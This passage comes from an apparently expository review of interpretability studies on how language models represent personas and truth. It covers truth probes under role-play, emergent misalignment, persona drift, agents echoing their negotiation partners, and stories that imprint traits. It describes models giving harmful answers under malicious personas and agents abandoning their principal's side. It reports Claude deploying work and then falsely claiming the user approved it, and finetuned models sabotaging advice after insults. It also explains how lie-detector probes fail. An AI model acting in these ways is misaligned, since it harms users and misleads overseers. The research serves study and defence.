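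3. For the reasoning test, the user instead asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. It might be whether light could cross a completely empty space. A model that reasons from the claim would say no, because light would have nothing to travel through.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after each kind of training.

| Training | Probe lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
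|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on a persona | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe lifts in Qwen followed the same order, at 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15. The model defended 17% of claims after finetuning on a persona, 42% after character training and 43% with emergent misalignment.

If Darwin is typical, a model finetuned to speak as him would defend the aether only about one time in seven. The prompt describes Darwin as a modest man who admits uncertainty, but acting modest doesn't fully explain this low rate, because the finetuned models defended 65% of the true claims that their personas believed. They defended only 0.5% of the falsehoods that their personas rejected. So the model treats Darwin's errors differently from his sound beliefs, even though the character would see no difference between them.

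Prompting and examples in context also left the truth scores largely intact. The roles generally lowered raw probe scores, but they consistently lowered them less for falsehoods the character accepts than for falsehoods the character rejects. The gap was 0.86 for prompting, 0.93 for finetuning, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for 32 examples. These gaps are in raw probe units, so they are not comparable with the lifts in the table. Playing Darwin makes the aether look less false relative to other falsehoods, which is a much weaker effect than making it look true.

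Part of that pattern does not depend on the particular persona. In a control for the in-context examples, measured at an earlier layer in Llama, facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, facts about other personas 0.67, and neutral Wikipedia-style facts 0.33. Most of the effect in Llama therefore appeared with any biographical material from the past. In Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

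The model also seems to represent whether the persona would accept a claim separately from whether the claim is true. A probe trained to distinguish falsehoods the persona would accept from those it would reject was right 95% of the time. The probe may partly have learned the typical topics of each set, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003), so it was clearly not just another truth probe.

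### Character training and emergent misalignment

Character training raised the scores of falsehoods that the persona's era accepted and lowered the scores of modern truths that it rejected, such as germ theory for a persona who lived before the 1850s. The character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The lighter methods had no such effect on truths. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that character training partly moves a model from playing a role to adopting a worldview.

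The size of that shift is uncertain. It was 0.12 at layer 30, the figure in the table, and 0.20 at layer 56. Both figures are differences between accepted and rejected falsehoods, so they are not quite the same measure as the other two lifts. Layer 56 is the better guide, because the researchers found that a probe trained on plain text separates true from false chat messages well at that layer of Llama but does no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The original model's probe showed a shift of only 0.04 at layer 56, although correcting its scale for the trained model raised this to 0.39.

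In the models with emergent misalignment, the change spread far beyond medicine. Llama's lift was 0.29 for claims denying historical atrocities, 0.27 for claims praising the people responsible for them, 0.16 for conspiracy theories and 0.01 for ordinary factual errors. The table's 0.28 is the average of the two categories that rose most. Across all 13 categories, including the neutral ones, the average lift was about 0.11. By that average, emergent misalignment looks closer to character training than it does in the table, though its effect on the worst claims was clearly larger.

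The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast with ordinary finetuning on a persona. After training on 7,049 examples in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, Llama had a lift of 0.17 and defended 3% of her false beliefs. Training on the same number of bad medical answers produced a lift of 0.44 and a defence rate of 46%.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that finetuning on a persona points the model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes its view of the world. As evidence, they cite how far the truth direction rotated during misalignment training. In Llama, its cosine with the original direction was 0.58, compared with 0.97 for persona finetuning at an earlier layer. But character training rotated it even further, to an average cosine of 0.40, so the rotation is not specific to emergent misalignment. The rise in the scores is better evidence,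 because it persisted when the researchers used the original model's probe. With that probe, the rise for claims denying atrocities grew from 0.29 to 0.48.

### Testing the probes on role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that Sturgeon and colleagues put the false claims in the user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself. Von Klinski's team had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer yes-or-no questions in their own words, once as the ordinary assistant and once as a persona who contradicts the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

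They then tested existing truth and lie probes using AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true answer above a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and lower values mean the probe tends to rank false answers higher. On Llama 3.3 70B, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But in that test, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant's prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt. When both answers followed the persona's prompt, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44.

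Von Klinski and colleagues traced these failures to things that usually go together with truth. In one test, the system message required an answer in square brackets and the question was "What is 7+6?" The researchers compared how the probes scored "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the format, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. On Llama, all but one of the existing probes tended to score the obedient answer higher, and the exception ranked answers backwards in several other tests. A model playing a flat-earther also obeys its instructions when it says that the Earth is flat, so a probe that tracks obedience would seem to show that the model believes it.

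The researchers fixed much of this by adding training examples in which the system message requires a wrong answer, and by labelling each answer by whether it was factually correct. Their new probe scored 0.98 on Llama's personas, with or without a shared prompt. So while Llama plays a flat-earther, its activations still show which answer the assistant would give. This result, from a stronger probe and answers the model wrote itself, supports Sturgeon and colleagues' main conclusion about prompted roles.

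The new probe performed worst on fictional worlds. With a shared prompt, it scored 0.89 for both the wizard and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation, compared with 1.00 for a conspiracy theorist. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training data describe these worlds so fully and consistently that the model's facts about them are entangled with its facts about the real world.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that their written reasoning revealed. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models merely told to lie. A probe that works on a model prompted to play Darwin may therefore be less reliable on a model that learned to play him through character training, or on a model with emergent misalignment.

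### Reversals during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They asked it yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", wrote in "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer, and read the activation at that word. They then added up how much higher the probe scored correct answers than incorrect ones:

M = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, qᵢ is a question, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are its correct and incorrect answers. If the margin M is negative, the probe scores the incorrect answers as more factual overall.

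A simple control showed that such a score can be misleading. The user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After two example exchanges with wrong answers, the margin for unrelated science questions turned negative. The model's beliefs about science are very unlikely to have changed, since it needs the right answer to give the opposite one. The probe had more likely learned to detect the answer that the situation called for. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a more robust probe on data that included opposite-day examples labelled by the real facts, much as von Klinski and colleagues later did, and used it for the rest of their main experiments.

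Next, they gave the model conversations that other models had produced, as if they were its own. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras, centres of energy in the body according to some Indian traditions, and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general facts but reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in the same way, as the table of its accuracy shows.

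| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of model it is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | 0% |

The reversal didn't depend on who had written the consciousness conversation, as the result was similar when the researchers held it with Gemma itself. Model size seemed to matter, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed somewhat less and the 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed at all.

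In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the representations switched with the side the model was speaking for. A lasting change of belief would not reverse with every message, so Lampinen and colleagues interpret the shifts as role-play. When the user said that the chakra conversation had been an evaluation, and the model's scripted reply criticised its earlier claims, the margin moved much of the way back but stayed below chance. The margin for general facts also fell, which the researchers had not expected.

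Stories had much less effect. In these tests, a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the representations very little. A story in which a language model with the tested model's name becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. This result, the closest to the case of Mara, suggests that writing about a character affects what a model represents as true less than speaking as the character does. The immersive simulation mode is unlikely to explain the difference, because smaller models enter it in both cases. But the tests included only two stories, and their content differed from that of the conversations.

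### Why the results seem to disagree

Both papers found that a role mainly affects claims connected with it, but they differ on the size of the effect. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, prompting a model to play Darwin makes the aether look slightly less false compared with other falsehoods. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, false claims overtake true ones. No one has run both methods on the same model and role, so any explanation of the difference is partly conjecture.

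One possible reason is that the papers read the probe at different points. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly read it at the end of a claim in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read it at "Yes" or "No" in the answer the model gives as the persona. The persona's answer seems more likely than the user's claim to reflect the persona's role. *Not One Belief* (2026) supports this for short factual answers. It fitted a probe at the first turn of a dialogue with Qwen2.5-7B and then kept it fixed. The probe's reading moved with the answer that the model kept after the user spoke again.

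Sturgeon and colleagues also scored their claims in the assistant's turn and got much the same results, so the change of speaker alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The exact token where a probe is applied can still matter a great deal. When von Klinski and colleagues moved a simple truth probe from the last token of an answer to the marker that ends the turn, its score on Llama's personas rose from 0.63 to 0.90.

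The claims tested also differ. The Darwin prompt doesn't mention the aether, so the model has to infer his view, whereas Lampinen and colleagues wrote their questions to match what each conversation had discussed. Their comparison with general facts shows that relevance matters within a conversation, but whether it explains the papers' different results is untested. A fair test would have the model argue for the aether as Darwin over several turns before researchers read the probe. A longer context alone is probably not enough, since 32 exchanges about a persona's life produced no such reversal, although the model never adopted many of those roles.

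The same contrast is evidence against one version of Ravfogel and colleagues' idea. If the chakra conversation led the model to treat the whole text as unreliable, the scores for general facts should have changed too. For the idea to hold, the model would have to track reliability by topic, for example by representing a speaker as wrong about chakras but right about physics. None of these experiments tested whether it does.

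Finally, Lampinen and colleagues' conversations are partly about the model itself. The answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) depends on whom "you" refers to. For a character who is conscious in the story of the conversation, "yes" is correct. The model might then be keeping its facts unchanged while taking "you" to mean another character. The story about a model with the same name had a larger effect, which fits this explanation, but it is only one story. The chakra conversation suggests that the model's nature need not be the main topic, though the model talks about itself there too. Researchers could test the idea by replacing "you" with a named character, or by repeating the conversation about someone else's consciousness.

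### From beliefs to conduct

For beliefs, a model meets the third condition if it uses its record of who believes what to affirm the aether when playing Darwin and deny it when answering as the assistant. The results for prompted roles are encouraging, because the assistant's answer can still be read from the activations while the model plays the role, and the model usually gives up the persona's errors when mildly challenged. Models seem to meet the condition less reliably on topics the persona has discussed at length, and after character training.

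Even for prompted roles, the evidence that the model uses this record is indirect. When challenged, the model was more likely to defend claims with higher truth scores. It defended about 7% of claims one standard deviation below the average score and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation is weak (r = 0.21) and doesn't show that the representation causes the model to defend a claim. Lampinen and colleagues read their probe after the answer was in the text, so they could not test what caused the answer. When they steered the model before it answered, a direction that normally favours "yes" favoured "no" after the chakra conversation, but not after the one about consciousness.

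The tests also don't show whether the assistant keeps a character's beliefs after the role ends. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the persona's system message in place even for finetuned and character-trained models, so their results only describe the model while it plays Darwin. The correction at the end of the chakra conversation is the closest any test comes to ending a role, and the recovery there was incomplete. A direct test would be to end the role, ask the assistant about the aether, and then edit the truth representation to see whether the answer changes.

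A model could get every fact right on such a test and still carry Mara's dishonesty into its behavior as the assistant. The results on emergent misalignment also show that a model's conduct can differ from its beliefs. In Llama, the truth scores of claims endorsing violence rose by only 0.03, yet the misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category. To learn whether playing Mara makes the assistant dishonest, researchers would have to give the assistant a chance to deceive a user after the role has ended.

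## How well does a model hold its assigned identity through a long conversation?

Suppose a user sends a model to buy a vase from Mara, whom another model is playing, with instructions to pay as little as possible. The buyer haggles for six messages. In the seventh, it praises the glass, offers free gift wrapping and says that the shop values its customers. Three different failures could produce that message:

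- The model has lost the record of who is who and could no longer say which speaker is the buyer.
- The model has the record but does not use it. If asked, it would say that it is the buyer, yet it writes like the seller.
- The model has moved to another persona, such as a shopkeeper or the helpful assistant it normally plays.

If a model loses its record of which traits belong to which character, binding has failed. A model may also keep the record but fail the condition that it use the record when choosing what to do. A change of persona may involve no binding error, since the traits the model shows may well belong to the character now speaking. These three cases look the same in a transcript, so distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as the model's answers about who is who or its activations while it speaks.

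### The Assistant Axis

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its assigned or default persona during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They built their measure in four steps:

1. They drew up 275 roles, from editor to ghost, with five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
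2. They ran every prompt with every question, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged the replies, and the researchers discarded those that didn't play the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role.
4. They collected 1,200 replies from the model as its ordinary self, averaged those activations too, and subtracted the average role vector.

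The result is the Assistant Axis:

a = h̄_assistant − (1/n) Σᵣ h̄ᵣ

Here h̄_assistant is the average activation for the ordinary assistant, h̄ᵣ is the vector for role r, and n is the number of roles that the model fully played. A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its average activation onto the vector a. A high value means the model is speaking much like the ordinary assistant.

The axis is also close to the main way the roles differ from one another. In a principal component analysis of the role vectors, the first component had bards, ghosts and sea monsters at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of this component, but at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine.

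Steering along the axis changes how the model identifies itself. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma invented nonhuman ones more often. With stronger steering, both shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

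Much of the axis seems to come from pretraining. Steering base models towards the assistant end made them complete "My job is to" with more supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer religious callings. This fits the persona selection model.

### Which conversations move a model

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had a frontier model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed within the assistant's normal range in conversations about coding and writing, but moved much further from the assistant end in conversations that resembled therapy or discussed the nature of AI. Models drifted most after messages that pressed them to reflect on themselves, demanded that they describe their experience, disclosed distress or asked for writing in a particular voice.

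The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Conversation length alone therefore doesn't explain the drift. A therapy conversation may end far from the assistant mainly because the user's messages keep prompting replies there.

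Ordinary requests can also return a model to its assistant identity. In one conversation, Qwen played an unscrupulous information broker and answered several unethical requests. After a series of everyday questions that called for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, although no one had ended the role, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

For roles assigned in a system prompt, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a different hypothesis, attention decay, in which the prompt loses influence as it becomes a smaller share of the text. The idea comes from a 2024 experiment, also summarised in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Under this hypothesis, the model could still read the prompt but would make less use of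 it. The hypothesis also predicts a gradual drift, whereas the default assistant's position seems to depend more on what the user has just said.

How often a model gives harmful answers depends on both its distance from the assistant and the role it is playing. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen one of the 275 roles in a first exchange and asked a harmful question in the next. Replies that started near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. Further away, the rate depended on the role. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although the two are about equally far from the assistant.

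The axis can therefore detect a change of persona but can't show whose traits the model has taken on. Like the immersive simulation mode, it can't show whether the change is a mistake. A model that writes in a poet's voice at the user's request would have a low reading even though it is doing what the user asked. Lu and colleagues didn't ask the drifting models who they were supposed to be, so a low reading is no evidence that a model has lost the record of who it is supposed to be.

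### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant can damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues also tried a lighter intervention, activation capping. It changes an activation h only when its component along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along it. If that component is at least τ, the last term is zero and h does not change. If it is lower, the formula raises it to τ. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of this component across a large collection of replies, both in and out of role, which is close to the assistant's average. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

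The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that paired a malicious persona with a harmful question. The models gave harmful replies to 65% to 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of such questions without the personas. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The researchers chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

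Capping also helped in conversations where no one set out to misuse the model. In one, a simulated user gradually came to believe that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Without the cap, Qwen told the user that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Given the same messages with the cap in place, it hedged. Since the cap holds only the persona steady, this is good evidence that moving away from the assistant helped to cause the harmful replies. But a large share of the replies to malicious personas stayed harmful even with the cap, so the axis doesn't capture everything that makes a role dangerous.

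### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short compared with the sessions in which models write software. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real coding-agent sessions, the longest with 2,484 user turns. They copied the conversation at various points, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy and discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. A model asked for its favourite programming language might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but name Python after a long session.

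Another model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the assistant). The drift gap is the difference between two averages:

Δ = (average score after filler text) − (average score after the real session)

The filler was meaningless text with the same length and turn structure, to control for length. Ding and colleagues ran one session of 1,242 user turns through 23 models, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and near zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In a later test of newer models, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, close to zero for GPT-6, and in between for Claude Fable 5.1.

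Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect. So the kind of text in the model's context seems to matter more than how long the model has been working, much as Lu and colleagues found for chat.

These models kept their assigned identity, and their answers to questions about it stayed near the top of the scale. Their tone changed, and so did how readily they stated preferences, but this is at most a mild change of persona. The scoring counts any stated preference as drift, so whether the change really is drift depends on the kind of assistant the developer wants. The measured effect also depends on the judge. In a comparison of five judges, some found drift on average and others found the reverse, although they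 agreed on which models drifted more.

In the cross-model test, Claude had written the session's replies, so most of the models were continuing from another model's words as if they were their own. The results may therefore partly show how readily a model picks up the manner of replies presented as its own. Inserting a short reminder that the model is an AI assistant without preferences brought nearly all the models close to the top score, but that comes close to telling the model how to answer.

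### Echoing between agents

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) report real cases like the buyer who starts to talk like Mara. They set up negotiations between two agents, models that can use tools and act for someone. One agent was a customer and the other a seller, each with private instructions and goals. They say an agent is echoing when it abandons its role and mirrors its partner, as when a customer starts to speak for the hotel.

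The experiment paired 22 customer agents with three seller agents, for a total of 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o read the transcripts and judged whether either agent had echoed. It agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. The conversations covered hotel booking, car sales and supply-chain purchasing. The table gives the echoing rates for some of the customer models in the domains where they echoed least and most.

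| Customer model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 10% |

GPT-4o echoed most often in car sales and least often in supply-chain purchasing. Larger models were not necessarily less prone to echoing, since the small Llama 3.1 8B echoed in only 11.5% of conversations. In doctor-patient consultations, most models never echoed, though Llama 3.1 8B did so 30% of the time.

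Reasoning before each reply made little difference. Models that reasoned echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and more reasoning effort didn't lower the rate. Telling the models playing customers that they were not responsible for the hotel's success helped some of them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in more than 60% of conversations. All of these models are more than a year old. GPT-5's low rates suggest that echoing is not inevitable.

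Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the role's instructions lose influence as the conversation gets longer. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it tended to begin as the parties were closing a deal. A customer summing up an agreed booking may slip into the seller's language however long the conversation has been.

The most effective remedy was to require each reply to contain a short statement of the agent's role and, separately, the message to its partner. This reduced echoing to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers did not try it on the Gemini models, which included the one that echoed most. If a model can state its role correctly and then behaves accordingly, it had probably retained that information and was failing to use it. But writing the role down also puts a fresh copy right before the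 message, so the remedy might work even if the model was losing track of its role.

A change of persona could explain the echoing just as plausibly. Customers echoed more often than sellers, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may favour the business's side of such exchanges. A hotel agent who offers help is much closer to the default assistant than a guest who wants a discount, so a model playing the customer may be reverting to the assistant and only seem to copy its partner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports a similar pattern in earlier work, where models forgot a user's constraints over many turns and fell back on their default behaviour. Shekkizhar and colleagues judged transcripts and did not examine activations, so their results fit all of these explanations. Measuring activations along the Assistant Axis could help distinguish them, because a model that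 was reverting to the assistant should move towards the assistant end.

Some mirroring is also normal. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models take over one speaker's lines in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. They compared each reply with the other speaker's previous turn. For length, for example, they used

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

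where a and b are the lengths of the two turns. People match each other's style to some extent, and the models often did so more. They matched length significantly more closely than the original human speakers in 62.5% of comparisons, and reused the other speaker's words more in 79%. Chat models generally did this less than base models, except that they repeated more names. The study measured only style, so it doesn't show that a model takes on a rude user's rudeness. It does mean that a customer who picks up a few of the hotel's phrases may have lost nothing.

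### Who said what

If a model has lost track of who said what, asking it should reveal the loss. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models from the Gemma and Llama families a list of word pairs. The user supplied both words in some pairs and only the first in others, where the model made up the second. The researchers then asked the models who had supplied the second word.

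When the question came straight after the pair, the models always recognised their own words. They were also usually right about the user's words, provided they had copied them correctly. When the question came only after a list of 10 or 20 pairs, the models identified 76% of the user's words but 38% of their own, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to attribute all the words to the user. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs.

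The mark that Li and colleagues found on the assistant's messages should help here, but some models lack it, and those that have it must still recall which message a word came from. Ranjan and colleagues' scores can't show whether the models lost that information or failed to use it, but one result suggests they failed to use it. When the researchers told Gemma 3 12B after each answer whether the answer was right, it began systematically attributing its own words to the user and the user's words to itself. It must still have been able to tell them apart to be wrong that consistently.

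Users of the programming tool Claude Code have described a more serious version of this error. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) reports that Claude decided some typos were intentional, deployed the work and then insisted that the user had said so. In a forum thread started by Young, users describe Claude writing messages in the user's voice and acting on them. When one user objected, Claude agreed that the message wasn't theirs and disregarded it. These are anecdotes, and the cause is disputed. Dwyer first suspected that the software around the model was labelling messages wrongly, in which case Claude would have correctly followed the labels it was given. Others have reported similar errors in other systems, often when a conversation was close to the maximum length.

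The error could also come from the model itself, because it doesn't rely only on labels to tell who is speaking. Role probes use a model's activations to estimate whom it represents as the speaker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the probes' readings depend on how text sounds as well as on its label.

Models can make additional errors when a conversation involves several people. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes assistants that mistook one speaker for another, attributed information to the wrong person and merged the beliefs of several participants. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) tested models that process speech and found that most of the leading ones failed at basic attribution. They relied on the meaning of the words and ignored the voice when they could have used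 both. Such a model might attribute a harsh remark to whoever seems harsh, so a mistaken idea of someone's character could lead to further mistakes about what they said.

### Separating the record from its use

*Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) most clearly distinguishes a model that has lost the record of what it was assigned from one that has the record but doesn't use it. Two copies of a model each read a private card with a priority for choosing a delivery service, such as speed for one and reliability for the other. Xu then passed information from one copy to the other and asked the receiver which priority it had been assigned, which one it was using now, and which one its partner had been assigned.

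The receiver got a text message from its partner in some runs and direct access to the partner's key-value cache, the stored results that attention uses from earlier tokens, in others. Xu placed this cache either at the same positions as the receiver's own text or in front of that text. The table shows how often the receiver named its partner's priority when answering the questions about itself.

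| What the receiver gets | Qwen3-4B, "assigned" | Qwen3-4B, "using now" | Llama-3.1-8B, "assigned" | Llama-3.1-8B, "using now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned text message | 15% | 43% | 0% | 42% |
| Cache at the same positions | 49% | 48% | 49% | 50% |
| Cache in front | 5% | 7% | 43% | 6% |

Llama's answers about which priority it had been assigned and which it was using did not always match, and either could name its partner's. After an unsigned message, it always identified its own assignment correctly but often reported following its partner's. Switching might be reasonable, but in the buyer's case it would mean serving the other side while still correctly identifying its own. With the cache in front, Llama nearly always reported using its own priority, yet in 43% of answers it named its partner's as the one it had been assigned.

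Moving the cache to the front made Qwen less likely to give its partner's priority in answer to any question about ownership, so its improvement in the last row doesn't show that it had learned which priority was whose. When asked for its partner's priority, Qwen answered correctly only 13% of the time, down from 17% with the overlapping cache.

Including a name in the text did surprisingly little to prevent these errors. The partner's card named its owner, and rewriting it in the third person made almost no difference. Order tags like those Dai and colleagues found might contribute, since each copy processed its own card separately and the two priorities could have the same tag. This is a guess, because Xu did not examine the models' activations. Xu's measure of use also relied only on the models' self-reports, and both models are small.

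When the partner signed its text message, neither model ever claimed the partner's priority as its own assignment, and both usually attributed it to the partner. Most conversations between people and models, or between agents, are still labelled text, so the worst confusion Xu found is mainly a risk for systems that let one model read another's internal state.

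## Do traits learned from stories stay with the characters who showed them?

The fourth condition is that a model trained on stories about Mara's lies should lie only when it plays her. This matters because traits learned in training carry over to every later conversation. In the experiments so far, models have not met this condition. The assistant picks up traits from characters it only narrated, especially characters that resemble the assistant.

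### Learning about chatbots from descriptions

The experiment with Pangolin, the chatbot described as answering in German, gave a more hopeful result. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 and LLaMA base models on descriptions of Pangolin and six other invented chatbots. These included Aardvark, which gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross, which answers incorrectly. They then tested whether a model did a chatbot's task when the prompt named that chatbot.

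When the training data repeated one description of each chatbot 300 times, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% before finetuning, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. When the data instead contained 300 paraphrases of each description, it succeeded 17% of the time.

When a model succeeds, it seems to have bound the trait to the name in its weights. The prompt supplies the name "Pangolin", the weights supply the habit of answering in German, and the name links the two, as a shared tag does within a text. But this link is weaker than one within a text. Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does, but they were much worse at doing it. When the prompt identified a chatbot only by a description, such as the company that made it, the model had to combine two facts from training, and the best score was 9%. The link can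 also work in only one direction. After training on a sentence that began with a fictitious mayor's name and ended with the office, a model couldn't complete a sentence that began with the office. Models can often answer questions in both directions when the text is in the prompt.

The 17% average is also weak evidence that each habit stays with its owner, since a model that answered in German under every name would score 14%. A further experiment tested this more directly. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. An English prompt asked Pangolin for a film review, and the reward for a reply y was

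R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · 1{y is in German}

where the sentiment score ran from 0 to 1. A model that had trained on the descriptions of Pangolin soon found the bonus and answered in German 88% of the time. A control model whose training data left Pangolin out never found it. But the first model then tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The descriptions had tied the habit to a name, and rewarding the habit loosened the tie, probably because nothing in the reward penalised other chatbots for speaking German.

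### How the stories work

*Story Imprinting* (2026) replaces the chatbots with human characters and the descriptions with stories. To make each story, a language model writes a dialogue between someone who needs help and someone who gives it. Given a second prompt, the model then adds narration around the dialogue, so the researchers can change the narration without changing the dialogue. The helper has a distinctive trait, such as starting to talk about bees whenever the other person tells them not to do something. If the assistant later does the same, it almost certainly learned this from the stories.

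Each story becomes one training example, in which a user asks for a story without mentioning the trait and the assistant replies with that story. The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi-K2.6 on these examples, then tested them in ordinary conversations with another model playing the user. They call it story imprinting when the assistant shows a character's trait in such a conversation.

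In the experiment closest to Mara's case, the sabotage stories have a helper who gives good advice until the other person insults them, then stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. In the benign stories, both people stay polite and the advice stays good. The researchers made three sets of 6,000 stories, containing 0, 100 and 2,000 sabotage stories, with the rest benign. All the stories were about everyday matters such as planning a trip, while the test conversations included more serious subjects, such as insulin doses and a tripping circuit breaker.

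When 100 of its training stories (1.7%) were sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it and in none in which the user stayed polite. When all the stories were benign, the rate after an insult was 0.9%. Increasing the number of sabotage stories from 100 to 2,000 raised the rate of severely harmful advice after an insult from 9.1% to 27.5%. Kimi's rate of harmful advice after an insult was 5.0% with no sabotage stories, 18.6% with 100, and 59.9% with 2,000.

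In some of these cases, the assistant might have been sycophantic, dropping safe advice because an angry user seemed to dislike it. To rule this out, the researchers wrote fixed messages in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one example, the user mentions that the painkiller naproxen once gave them hives and wheezing, and asks about pad thai. The user then insults the assistant's writing style and asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a headache. Ibuprofen is unsafe for this user because it is related to naproxen.

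After 2,000 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 recommended the unsafe option after an insult in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the scenario, and almost never to a polite user. After only 100, it almost never did so even when insulted. For GPT-4.1, the finding that fewer than 2% of stories are enough therefore depends on the test that allows for sycophancy. Kimi's results support the finding somewhat better, with unsafe recommendations in 3% to 22% of cases after 100 sabotage stories. But they are also noisier, since Kimi recommended ibuprofen to insulting users 13% of the time after benign stories alone, and made some unsafe recommendations to polite users too after 2,000 sabotage stories.

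### A preference shown only in body language

The sabotage stories contain the harmful advice itself, so the assistant could be copying a kind of speech. In a second experiment, no character says anything that shows the trait. The helper gives good advice on both spreadsheets and emotional support, and only the narration hints at which kind of task the helper likes. For example, one helper reaches for the keyboard before she has looked away from the person asking, and another stops mid-keystroke when spreadsheets come up. Two language models checked the narration, and the researchers removed any story in which either model found the preference stated outright.

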